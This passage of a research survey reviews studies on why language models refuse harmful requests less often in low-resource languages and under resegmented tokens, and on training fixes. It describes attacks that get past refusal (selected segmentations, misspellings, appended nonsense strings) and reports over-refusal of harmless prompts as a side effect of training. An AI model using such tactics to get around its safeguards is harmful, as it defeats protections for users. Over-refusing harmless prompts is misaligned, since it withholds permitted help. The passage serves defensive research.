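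This is possible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while refusal seems to depend on their size. Suppose English prompts score about 2 if harmless and 10 if harmful, and the model refuses above 6. If harmless Khmer prompts score 0 and harmful ones 4, the AUC for Khmer is still perfect, but the model refuses none of them. In the real data, harmful prompts in low-resource languages also scored lower on average, and Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the direction to get the most refusals.

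They then built a classifier that determines whether to add or remove the direction for each prompt. They trained it on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Across the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

The requests that the models still answered with the direction added point to different problems in different models. The classifier had mislabelled 94% of Gemma's as harmless, but had correctly labelled 68% of Qwen's as harmful. In Amharic, for example, the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests as harmful, yet Qwen still didn't refuse 52.1% of the full set with the direction added. A lack of activation along this direction therefore can't fully explain why Qwen fails to refuse.

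The paper concludes, more cautiously than its title, that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures. The information could still be present but poor.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) supports the same side of the dispute with better-matched prompts. It examined Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that reasons in writing before it answers, using 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was nearly the same in English as in the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90.

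The direction was stronger in English, however. The average gap between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. These figures suggest that detection is also somewhat weaker in the Indian languages, although Kompella and Mahajan write that the gap in refusal is "not a detection failure".

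The steering test is better evidence than the AUC that the model retains some information about harm. The test took requests in the Indian languages that Sarvam had answered and added the harm direction at every step of its response. Sarvam then refused 65% of the harmful requests but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In the English segmentation experiment, steering strong enough to restore refusal also made OLMo-2-7B refuse 55% of harmless requests. The effect of steering on Sarvam depended much more on whether the request was harmful, so the model must still have represented some difference between harmful and harmless requests.

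Kompella and Mahajan place the main failure later in the network. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer has 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to six of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan picked the ten experts in each layer whose use best predicted that a prompt was harmful, then compared the lists. The overlap between English and the Indian languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in the last layer. Safety training in English may therefore strengthen late connections that a Tamil request doesn't use. The evidence is correlational, and they present this only as a candidate explanation.

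Tamil and Malayalam build much longer words than Hindi or Punjabi, yet their harm directions were about as strong and about as close to the English one. Any effect of morphology on the harm signal was too small to show up here. But Sarvam's tokenizer might split all five languages equally finely, and Kompella and Mahajan don't report token counts. Sarvam also writes most of its reasoning in the Latin alphabet even when the request is in an Indian language, so it could restate the request in English before deciding whether to refuse.

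Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LASA* that the harm signal depends on how well the model knows the language. They trained a small classifier on the middle layers of Qwen2.5 models using prompts in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested it on Swahili. Its accuracy rose with the model's score on a general-knowledge test in Swahili and levelled off in the strongest models. A model that hardly knows a language therefore can't be expected to detect harm in it. A curve with three adjustable parameters fit this relationship almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), though a curve that flexible could fit a handful of models well by chance.

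### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A request for a recipe differs from a request for malware in topic, tone and vocabulary, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm. Two other studies used harmless prompts that were harder to distinguish from the harmful ones.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each of 385 harmful English prompts with a version that replaced the harmful phrase with a harmless one and kept the sentence structure and length. It translated the pairs into 17 languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Unlike Aziz and colleagues, it trained a separate probe for each language, so a probe could succeed even if the model represented harm differently in that language.

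The study sorted the languages into four tiers by amount of training data. In the upper three tiers, which include Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.85. The probes performed worse in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu their performance approached chance in the late layers of all three models. Turkish is a useful case because of its rich morphology. Its harm signal was readable, but the study doesn't include fertility, so it can't show whether splitting weakened the signal.

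Ifebi and colleagues also classified each failure as "upstream" (the harm signal is too weak), "downstream" (the harm signal is adequate but something suppresses refusal), or "mixed" (both the harm and refusal signals are weak). Most failures were mixed, a few in the lowest tier were upstream, and none were downstream. Ifebi and colleagues describe the typical failure as a usable harm signal that falls short of the threshold for refusal. This is close to the shifted scores that Aziz and colleagues found, but it differs from a model fully recognizing harm and still not refusing.

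The changed phrases still make the probes' task much easier. In one example, a letter "inciting violence" becomes a letter "encouraging peace", so a probe that had learned only which words sound violent would get the pair right. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) made this shortcut much less useful by using XSTest, which contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

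They trained a probe only on English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The table shows the probe's AUC for English and six of those nine, both with unrelated harmless prompts and with harmless prompts that sound similar to harmful ones.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | Qwen2.5-7B, similar | Aya-Expanse-8B, unrelated | Aya-Expanse-8B, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
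| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probe seems to separate harmful prompts from unrelated harmless ones in every language. When the harmless prompts sound similar to the harmful ones, it still works in English, French and Vietnamese but does little better than chance in Amharic. A high AUC on the easier test therefore can't show that a model represents harm well in a low-resource language.

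The comparison has some weaknesses. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, from the commands in AdvBench to the requests in XSTest, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop. (One passage in the paper calls the 200 harmful XSTest prompts safe, which seems to be a slip, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.)

Translation is a bigger problem. Many XSTest prompts are harmless only because an English word has a second meaning. If the translation of "kill" in the computer question can refer only to killing a living thing, the translated prompt may really sound harmful. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well on this check, yet in Qwen the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But the check measures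 how many short character sequences match across the whole text, so it can miss a single wrong word that makes a harmless request harmful.

### Whether the results can be reconciled

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are compared by what their probes had to tell apart and where the probes came from.

| Study | Harmless prompts | Languages used to train the probe | Result in low-resource languages |
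|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | unrelated instructions | ten high-resource languages | AUC mostly above 0.85 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | same sentence, harmful phrase replaced | the tested language | near chance in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu |
| Balani and Panda | requests that sound harmful | English | AUC from 0.55 to 0.80 |

Aziz et al. and Ifebi et al. both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Yoruba, but only Aziz et al. found the harm signal clearly readable in that language. The most likely reason for the difference is the harmless prompts used for comparison. A model that knows little Yoruba may pick up the general topic of a request, or a few alarming words, without working out what the user wants. That is enough to tell a request for malware from one for a recipe, but it may not be enough to trigger a refusal.

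Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades. Their English probe can't establish this, because a low-resource language might encode harm in a direction that the probe doesn't detect. Probes trained on Amharic or Telugu, with the same similar-sounding prompts, would settle the question. The near-chance results for Yoruba and Zulu are stronger evidence of degradation, because the training data for the Yoruba and Zulu probes included the tested language.

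The results from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are harder to fit in. They compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If **r**_en is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English and **r**_ℓ is the same difference in another language, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is

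$$\frac{\mathbf{r}_{en} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{en} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{en}} \times 100\%$$

For literal translations at layer 16, this share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27.3%. Oppong and colleagues see this as evidence against a shared representation of harm across languages. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to the local culture gave similarly low shares, so literal translation was probably not the cause.

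A probe can reach a high AUC with a small positive share. Even if harmful and harmless prompts lie only a tenth as far apart as in English, the probe can still separate them if prompts vary very little within each group. A negative share is incompatible with a high AUC because it means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. The share for Swahili in Qwen2.5 was −1.1%, but Balani and Panda's English probe reached an AUC of 0.991 for Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B with unrelated prompts.

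The two studies used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues compared all the models at the same layer. Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer varies between languages, so a fixed layer could miss part of the signal. If the harmless prompts in the two languages also covered different topics, the comparison would mix differences in topic with differences in harm. Running both methods on the same prompts would show how much of the conflict is real.

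Researchers also disagree about how similar the harm directions are across languages, partly because they used different methods. Kompella and Mahajan found a cosine similarity of 0.90, or an angle of about 26 degrees. Ifebi and colleagues found angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and other high-resource languages, and 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource tier. Kompella and Mahajan compared averages over many prompts, which cancel much of the noise, while Ifebi and colleagues compared the weights of separately trained probes. With 770 prompts and thousands of dimensions, two probes can classify equally well with quite different weights, so the angles between probes probably overstate how much the languages differ.

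The evidence suggests that the answer depends on how well a model handles the language. In languages it handles fairly well, the internal harm signal is usually present but weaker than in English, and often too weak to trigger a refusal. In the languages it handles worst, the signal itself is poor. Most of these studies used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A larger model that handles Yoruba better may fail there as smaller models do in Hindi, with a harm signal that is present but too weak to trigger a refusal.

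### Whether splitting words could weaken the signal

Shah and colleagues suggest that models bind safety concepts only loosely when the tokenizer splits a language's words into many tokens. Balani and Panda propose more specifically that this high fertility may weaken the harm signal at the final prompt token. Neither study tested its hypothesis, but we can use what we know about attention to work out how this might happen.

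Attention carries information about the request to the last prompt token by adding up a vector **v**ⱼ from each earlier token with a weight aⱼ:

$$\mathbf{o} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j = 1$$

Suppose only one word in a 20-word request makes it harmful. If each word is one token and all tokens get equal weight, the harmful word contributes 5% of the total. If a tokenizer instead splits every word into four pieces, the request has 80 tokens, and the model can put the harmful word together only at its last piece. If the other three pieces carry no sign of harm, the word's contribution falls to 1.25%.

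The signal could weaken even more if the model only partly rebuilds the word. But attention weights are far from equal in practice. A model that has learned to detect harmful words can give the last piece as much weight as a whole word, and then the signal doesn't weaken. The usual splits of common words also appear many times in training, so a model could have learned this for any language with enough text.

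*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) showed that a harm signal can fade before the end of a prompt, although not because of word splitting. The study tested three English-language setups in which a longer, misleading prompt contained a harmful request. In 279 cases where a probe missed the harm at the last token and the original request could be located, the same probe detected the harm at the request. But when Doda used the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probe also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. A high score in the middle of a prompt may therefore reflect an alarming word rather than a harmful request.

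Balani and Panda's fertility figures offer only weak support. They counted tokens per word of the English original, which keeps the count from being skewed by languages that pack more into each word. Across the nine languages, those with more tokens tended to lose more AUC when the harmless prompts sounded harmful. The correlation was 0.59 in Qwen (p = 0.093) and 0.72 in Aya (p = 0.029). After they controlled for translation quality and resource tier, neither correlation was statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to rule out an effect.

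Individual languages don't follow the pattern closely. In Qwen, Hindi needed 5.34 tokens per English word and Amharic 5.16, but Amharic lost six times as much AUC. Balani and Panda treat Hindi as an exception in both models. In Aya, however, Hindi's smaller loss is what the hypothesis predicts, because Hindi needed 3.93 tokens per English word and Amharic needed 8.06. Telugu needed the most tokens in both models, yet in Qwen it lost about as much AUC as Swahili and only half as much as Amharic.

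Aziz and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same examples, one that averages over all the tokens and one that reads only the last. The last-token classifier did about as well or better. This counts slightly against the hypothesis, because if the harm signal faded on its way to the last token, the averaging classifier should have had an advantage. The test isn't decisive, though, because averaging also dilutes a signal that sits on only a few tokens.

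A better test would use the same requests in languages with different fertility and measure the harm signal at both the last token of the harmful word and the end of the prompt. If splitting dilutes the signal, the signal should be about equally strong at the word in every language but fade more by the end of the prompt in high-fertility languages. If the signal is already weak at the word, the model has probably failed to rebuild or understand the word. Poor knowledge of the language could cause that even if the tokenizer kept every word whole.

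## Training experiments: can refusal be made to hold across segmentations?

If models refuse less because they have never seen resegmented text, the obvious remedy is to fine-tune them on some. Developers can resegment the prompts, the answers or both, and this choice mostly affects how the model writes afterward. Whether the model refuses depends largely on whether the fine-tuning data includes harmful requests.

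### Resegmenting the answer or the prompt

Wolf and colleagues proved two results about these choices. The first concerns the answer. Let q(t | x) be the probability that the training procedure picks segmentation t for the answer text x. A token sequence decodes to only one text, so the probability that the model gives to the sequence is a product:

$$P(t) = P(x)\,P(t \mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the segmentations gives the expected loss for this answer:

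$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim q}[-\log P(t)] = -\log P(x) - \sum_t q(t \mid x) \log P(t \mid x)$$

The first term is the loss for predicting the text. The second is the extra loss for predicting how the procedure will split it, and it has two parts:

$$-\sum_t q(t \mid x) \log P(t \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_t q(t \mid x) \log q(t \mid x)}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_t q(t \mid x) \log \frac{q(t \mid x)}{P(t \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

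The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the procedure. It is never negative and is zero when the two match. The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the model, so training can't remove it.

With canonical answers, one segmentation has probability 1 and the entropy is zero. But suppose the answer is "revolution" and the procedure picks one of its nine segmentations from the small example vocabulary with equal probability. The entropy is then

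$$H(q) = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{1}{9} \log \frac{1}{9} = \log 9 \approx 2.2 \text{ nats}$$

Even a model that is certain of the word can give each token sequence a probability of only 1/9. Ten such words would add about 22 nats unrelated to the answer's meaning.

The second result concerns the prompt. Suppose the procedure resegments the prompt Z as s and leaves the answer X canonical. It picks s without looking at the answer, so s contains no information about the answer beyond what the text of the prompt already gives. The lowest possible loss is therefore

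$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X \mid s)] = H(X \mid Z)$$

which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt is known. This is also the minimum for canonical prompts. A model reaches it by giving the same answer probabilities for every segmentation of the prompt. Resegmented prompts therefore fill the gap that canonical training leaves, without changing the right behaviour on canonical prompts.

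The result describes an ideal model with unlimited data. Fine-tuning a real model on a few thousand prompts can still make it worse at other tasks.

StochasTok, which Sims and others published in 2026, resegments both prompts and answers. It repeatedly picks a token at random and splits it into two smaller ones. The number of splits is α times the number of tokens. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B this way, the model learned to write split tokens itself, as expected from the first result. At α = 0.3, 5.9% of the tokens it wrote were non-canonical, and at α = 2.7, 92.3%. Training on resegmented prompts alone kept the share below 0.1%.

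### Consistency training

Wolf and colleagues therefore resegmented only the prompt. Their method, consistency training, requires no hand-written refusals because the model already refuses the canonical requests and can serve as its own teacher. They made two copies of the chat model, a fixed reference and a student that they trained.

For each prompt, the researchers drew eight segmentations at random from all the valid ones. These averaged 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical version. The chat-format markers stayed canonical. The reference model then generated an answer of up to 128 tokens to the canonical prompt. The researchers measured how much the student's processing of each version differed from the reference's processing of the canonical one.

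If d₀ is the difference for the canonical prompt and d₍₁₎ and d₍₂₎ are the two largest differences among the eight alternatives, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_0 + d_{(1)} + d_{(2)}}{3}$$

The canonical term keeps the student from drifting on ordinary prompts. Training on only the two worst alternatives took less computation than training on all eight and worked about as well.

The difference can be measured in the model's output or in its hidden states. The output-based version compares the probabilities for each next token of the reference's answer y:

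$$D_{\text{out}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid t_i, y_{<j})}$$

Here t_c is the canonical prompt, tᵢ is the alternative, and v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the reference opens with a refusal with probability 0.99, but the student, given the split request, does so with probability 0.5. If we treat all other openings as a single outcome, the first position adds about 0.64 nats to the loss, and it adds nothing once the student also reaches 0.99.

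The representation-based version compares the hidden states **h** at the last token of the prompt and doesn't need an answer:

$$D_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta^\ell(t_i) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}^\ell(t_c) \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{ref}}^\ell(t_c) \rVert^2}$$

This is the relative squared distance that Wolf and colleagues also used to measure how far resegmentation moves the hidden state, averaged over OLMo-2-7B's 32 layers.

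The training run used 5,600 prompts. Of these, 1,547 were harmful, drawn repeatedly from 320 AdvBench requests, and the rest were everyday instructions from Alpaca. The other 200 AdvBench requests were the test set.

### Effects on refusal and accuracy

The researchers searched for new segmentations that would defeat each trained model, so a model couldn't pass by resisting only the ones that had worked on the original. The table gives the results for OLMo-2-7B. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused. The last three columns give accuracy for the original model and changes in percentage points for the others.

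| Training | Unsafe responses, selected segmentations | Over-refusal | General knowledge | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Own answers, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.3 | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, resegmented prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
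| Consistency, output-based | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency, representation-based | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Both consistency methods nearly eliminated harmful answers without increasing over-refusal. Their average rates, 2.0% for the output-based method and 3.8% for the other, are too close to rank them, since individual training runs ranged from 1% to 3% and from 1% to 8% respectively. Training on canonical prompts alone lowered the rate only slightly, so most of the improvement comes from the resegmented prompts. StochasTok's advantage over canonical training is less certain, because their order reversed under the HarmBench judge.

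Supervised fine-tuning on resegmented prompts, with Alpaca's answers and the reference's refusals as targets, protected the model as well as consistency training did but reduced accuracy more. The over-refusal rate was 23.5% in one run but 9.2% and 11.0% in two others. Consistency training may do less damage because the student imitates answers in its own style.

The side effects were worse for smaller models. In Llama-3.2-3B, output-based training lowered the unsafe-response rate from 32.0% to 0.5%, but over-refusal rose from 6% to 19% and instruction following fell by 21.6 points. In gemma-3-4b, the unsafe-response rate fell from 38.5% to 9.5% and over-refusal didn't rise, but instruction following fell by 22.7 points.

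Representation-based training lowered the unsafe-response rates of these two models to 1.5% and 4.0%, but it damaged them badly. Llama lost 29.3 points in general knowledge, and gemma lost 54.1 points in mathematics. Even on canonical harmful requests, 24% of Llama's answers were degenerate text, such as a single repeated token. Wolf and colleagues counted these answers as safe, so part of the apparent gain in refusal is degenerate text. A variant that also matched hidden states along the answer worked better, with unsafe-response rates of 0.5% and 9.5%, and neither model lost more than 14 points on any of the three benchmarks.

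In OLMo-2-7B, consistency training also preserved the refusal signal. Wolf and colleagues applied the original model's refusal probe, unchanged, to the retrained models. Under segmentations selected against each model, the probe labelled 92.1% of harmful requests as harmful after output-based training and 98.4% after representation-based training, compared with 31.7% in the original. The 98.4% is unsurprising, since representation-based training trains the model to reproduce the hidden states that the probe reads. The 92.1% is more informative because output-based training doesn't require the signal to stay in its original direction.

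### Training on harmless prompts alone

If refusal fails because the model reads split text badly, training on harmless split text should restore refusal. Wolf and colleagues tested this by repeating the output-based training with only the harmless prompts. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with the one trained on both kinds of prompt. The distances are for harmful requests, split in the ways that had been most effective against the original model.

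| | Original | Trained on harmless prompts | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from canonical hidden state, layer 16 | 0.690 | 0.339 | 0.074 |
| Distance from canonical hidden state, layer 32 | 0.583 | 0.133 | 0.013 |
| Refusal probe: labelled harmful | 31.7% | 33.3% | 92.1% |
| Unsafe responses | 40.0% | 31.5% | 2.0% |

Training on harmless prompts reduced the distance between the segmentations' last-layer representations by about three quarters, even though the training included no harmful requests. But the model still gave harmful answers to 31.5% of harmful requests, and the probe's accuracy hardly changed. Making the representations of two segmentations similar therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse both.

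This is possible because the distance combines thousands of dimensions, while refusal depends largely on one direction. If **r** is that direction, scaled to length 1, and **x** is the displacement of the hidden state, the distance splits into

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert^2} = \frac{(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{r})^2}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_\perp \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert^2}$$

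where **x**⊥ is the part of the displacement at right angles to **r**. Suppose, for illustration, that the refusal signal makes up 10% of the squared length of the canonical hidden state. Losing it completely would add only 0.10 to the distance, so a total of 0.133 could hide a complete loss of the signal. The model trained on both kinds of prompt had a distance of 0.013, which leaves no room for that.

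The representations were also less similar at layer 16 than at the last layer. About half of the original distance remained at layer 16, where Wolf and colleagues had computed the direction that restores refusal. The probe figures come from segmentations selected against each model separately. On the segmentations selected against the original model, the probe labelled 44.4% of requests as harmful after harmless-only training, up from 31.7%. So the training recovered some of the signal, but a new search for segmentations could suppress it again.

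Better reading of resegmented text may also reduce unsafe responses by more than the fall from 40.0% to 31.5% indicates, because fine-tuning on harmless text can itself weaken refusal. Supervised fine-tuning on canonical Alpaca prompts raised the unsafe-response rate to 50.0%. The same kind of training with deeply resegmented prompts gave 33.0%, 17 points lower.

Even so, training on harmless text left most of the problem unsolved. This is evidence against poor comprehension as the main cause, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on particular tokens. Alpaca instructions seldom contain the words that make a request harmful, so the model may have had little training in recognizing those words when they are split differently. Training on harmless prompts that use the same words, such as questions about how to remove malware, would be a stricter test.

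Training on only harmful prompts doesn't work either. A model trained that way refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The exact mix of harmful and harmless prompts seems to matter less. With representation-based training, the unsafe-response rate was 3.5% when a tenth of the prompts were harmful and 1.5% when half were, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

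### How much variety the training needs

Light resegmentation gave much weaker protection. Output-based training left the unsafe-response rate at 16.5% when prompts were split with StochasTok's method, which multiplied the token count by only 1.28, compared with 2.0% when the count was multiplied by 3.62.

The two sampling methods also differ in which segmentations they can produce. Steger and colleagues point out that StochasTok can't produce some segmentations because it always replaces one token with two. In the small example vocabulary, no two tokens join to make "revolution", so StochasTok can't split that word. It also produces some segmentations more often than others. But how finely the text is split seems to matter more than these limitations. When Wolf and colleagues applied StochasTok to both prompts and answers at α = 5.5, the token count rose by a factor of 3.3 and the unsafe-response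 rate fell to 4.5%.

More segmentations can't replace more prompts, at least in output-based training. Wolf and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on an eighth as many distinct prompts, including 40 harmful ones. They either kept eight segmentations per prompt or raised the number to 64 to make up for the missing prompts. The unsafe-response rates below come from sampled answers. WildJailbreak is another collection of harmful requests that the model didn't see in training.

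| Training | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 32.4% | 75.9% |
| All prompts, 8 segmentations each | 2.2% | 16.1% | −7.5 points |
| An eighth of the prompts, 8 segmentations each | 6.0% | 17.8% | −15.9 points |
| An eighth of the prompts, 64 segmentations each | 20.6% | 39.9% | −25.9 points |

The extra segmentations made the model worse on every measure. The result for the full set of prompts also shows that protection carries over only partly to a new collection of requests. OLMo-2-7B's training and test requests both came from AdvBench, so its 2.0% is probably too optimistic for harmful requests in general.

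The variant that matched hidden states along the answer didn't need as many prompts. Its unsafe-response rate on AdvBench stayed below 3% in every condition. Wolf and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, an explanation based on what the two losses penalize. For a small displacement **x** in the last layer, the output-based loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{x}^\top G\,\mathbf{x}$$

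where the matrix G gives weight only to directions that change the next-token probabilities. Fitting a few prompts very closely may therefore disturb the same directions that the model uses for other tasks. The representation-based loss spreads its penalty over all directions. Each condition had only one training run, so smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

### Misspellings and other attacks

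Consistency training also protected OLMo-2-7B against random misspellings, although the training contained none. With eight characters replaced at random, the unsafe-response rate fell from 19.5% to 0.0% after output-based training and to 1.0% after representation-based training. Training on harmless prompts alone raised it to 26.5%. The output-based model didn't refuse misspelled everyday instructions more often, but its refusals of misspelled harmless XSTest prompts rose by 6.4 points. The transfer to misspellings fits the idea that models treat unusual segmentations much like misspellings.

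*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) reports a related result for words respelled by sound. Training a model to give equal outputs for the original and respelled prompts restored the representations that the respelling had suppressed.

Misspellings selected to defeat refusal were much harder to resist than random ones. They still produced harmful answers to 41.6% of requests after output-based training and 46.7% after representation-based training, compared with 50.0% before training. Output-based training also made OLMo-2-7B and gemma more vulnerable to a different attack, which appends a string of nonsense to the request. The unsafe-response rate rose from 65.5% to 81.6% for OLMo-2-7B and from 46.5% to 73.5% for gemma. Representation-based training lowered the rate for this attack in all three models. Training for consistent refusal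 across segmentations therefore does not ensure robustness to other attacks, and can reduce it.

### Why another study found no selective repair

Li and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They fine-tuned models from five families on requests with misspellings that fragment safety-related words, producing 55 trained versions. Supervised fine-tuning stopped the attacks in three of the five families, but only by also making the models refuse more harmless prompts. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO). In the three families where they had ruled out effects of training-set size, no DPO setting worked reliably across random seeds and sets of prompts.

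They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, and they limit their conclusion to the version they used. But LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Wolf and colleagues also trained OLMo-2-7B with LoRA of the same size. The unsafe-response rate under selected segmentations was 49.0% after training on 30 canonical copies of each example, and 12.0% after training on 30 copies in varied segmentations. Over-refusal was about the same, at 8.6% with canonical copies and 9.0% with varied ones. LoRA protected this model less well than full training did, but it didn't cause general refusal.

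The type of input is a more likely reason. Li and colleagues changed the spelling, so their models had to recognize altered words as well as unfamiliar tokens. They also chose the misspellings for their effect on safety-related words. Consistency training hardly helped OLMo-2-7B against selected misspellings either, so Wolf and colleagues' method might also have failed on Li and colleagues' test.

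The training targets may matter as well. A model can lower its loss on harmful fragmented prompts by learning to refuse anything fragmented, or by refusing more in general. To prevent this, the training data needs harmless prompts that are fragmented in the same way and paired with helpful answers. Consistency training includes them automatically because it trains the model to copy the reference's behavior on every prompt, harmful or harmless. Without harmless prompts, a model can over-refuse, as did the one that Wolf and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone.

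The studies also disagree less than their headline results suggest. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, over-refusal tripled in Llama-3.2-3B after output-based training and stayed level in the other two models. Selective repair is therefore possible, but adding the missing data doesn't guarantee it. Both studies included Gemma-3-4B, so running both training methods on that model with the same requests would directly test which difference matters.

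### Random segmentation in task training

Training on varied segmentations also makes models more reliable on ordinary tasks. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter Llama model for letter games on 10,000 questions, each segmented in ten random ways. When they drew the training segmentations uniformly from all those with a given number of splits, accuracy on the worst segmentations was 69.6%, compared with 6.1% after training on canonical segmentations. Accuracy on canonically segmented questions stayed close to 94%.

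Steger and colleagues also tried resegmenting the solved examples in the prompts of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without changing its weights. This raised accuracy on randomly segmented science questions from 71.3% to 75.2%. They tested only question answering, and did not test whether resegmented examples of refused requests would similarly help a model refuse.

Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether such training carries over between languages. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 science questions in English, then tested it in 27 languages.

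| Training | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random segmentation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies in varied segmentations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning in English raised accuracy across languages, but fine-tuning on canonically segmented copies produced most of the same gain. Varying the segmentations added about one point on randomly segmented questions. The relative drop in accuracy under random segmentation was no smaller than before training, so the model did not become less sensitive to segmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi say the training improves robustness across languages, but this is true only in comparison with canonical fine-tuning.

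Their results don't show whether consistency training in English would protect refusal in Hungarian or Arabic. Wolf and colleagues' experiment with harmless prompts gives reason to doubt that it would, because even in English, better processing of split text left most of the refusal problem unsolved.

### Refusal training in several languages

A more direct way to improve refusal in other languages is to train on refusals in those languages, without changing the tokenizer or the segmentation. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this for 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, then used DPO to teach the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers.

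The table gives unsafe-response rates on 1,400 harmful requests per language. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which add many grammatical endings to words.

| Model | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
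|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusal direction removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| Then trained in English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Then trained in all languages except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Then trained in all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training the 70-billion-parameter model on refusals in all 12 languages worked far better than training it on English refusals alone. In Slovenian, the unsafe-response rate was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples, which may account for part of the difference.

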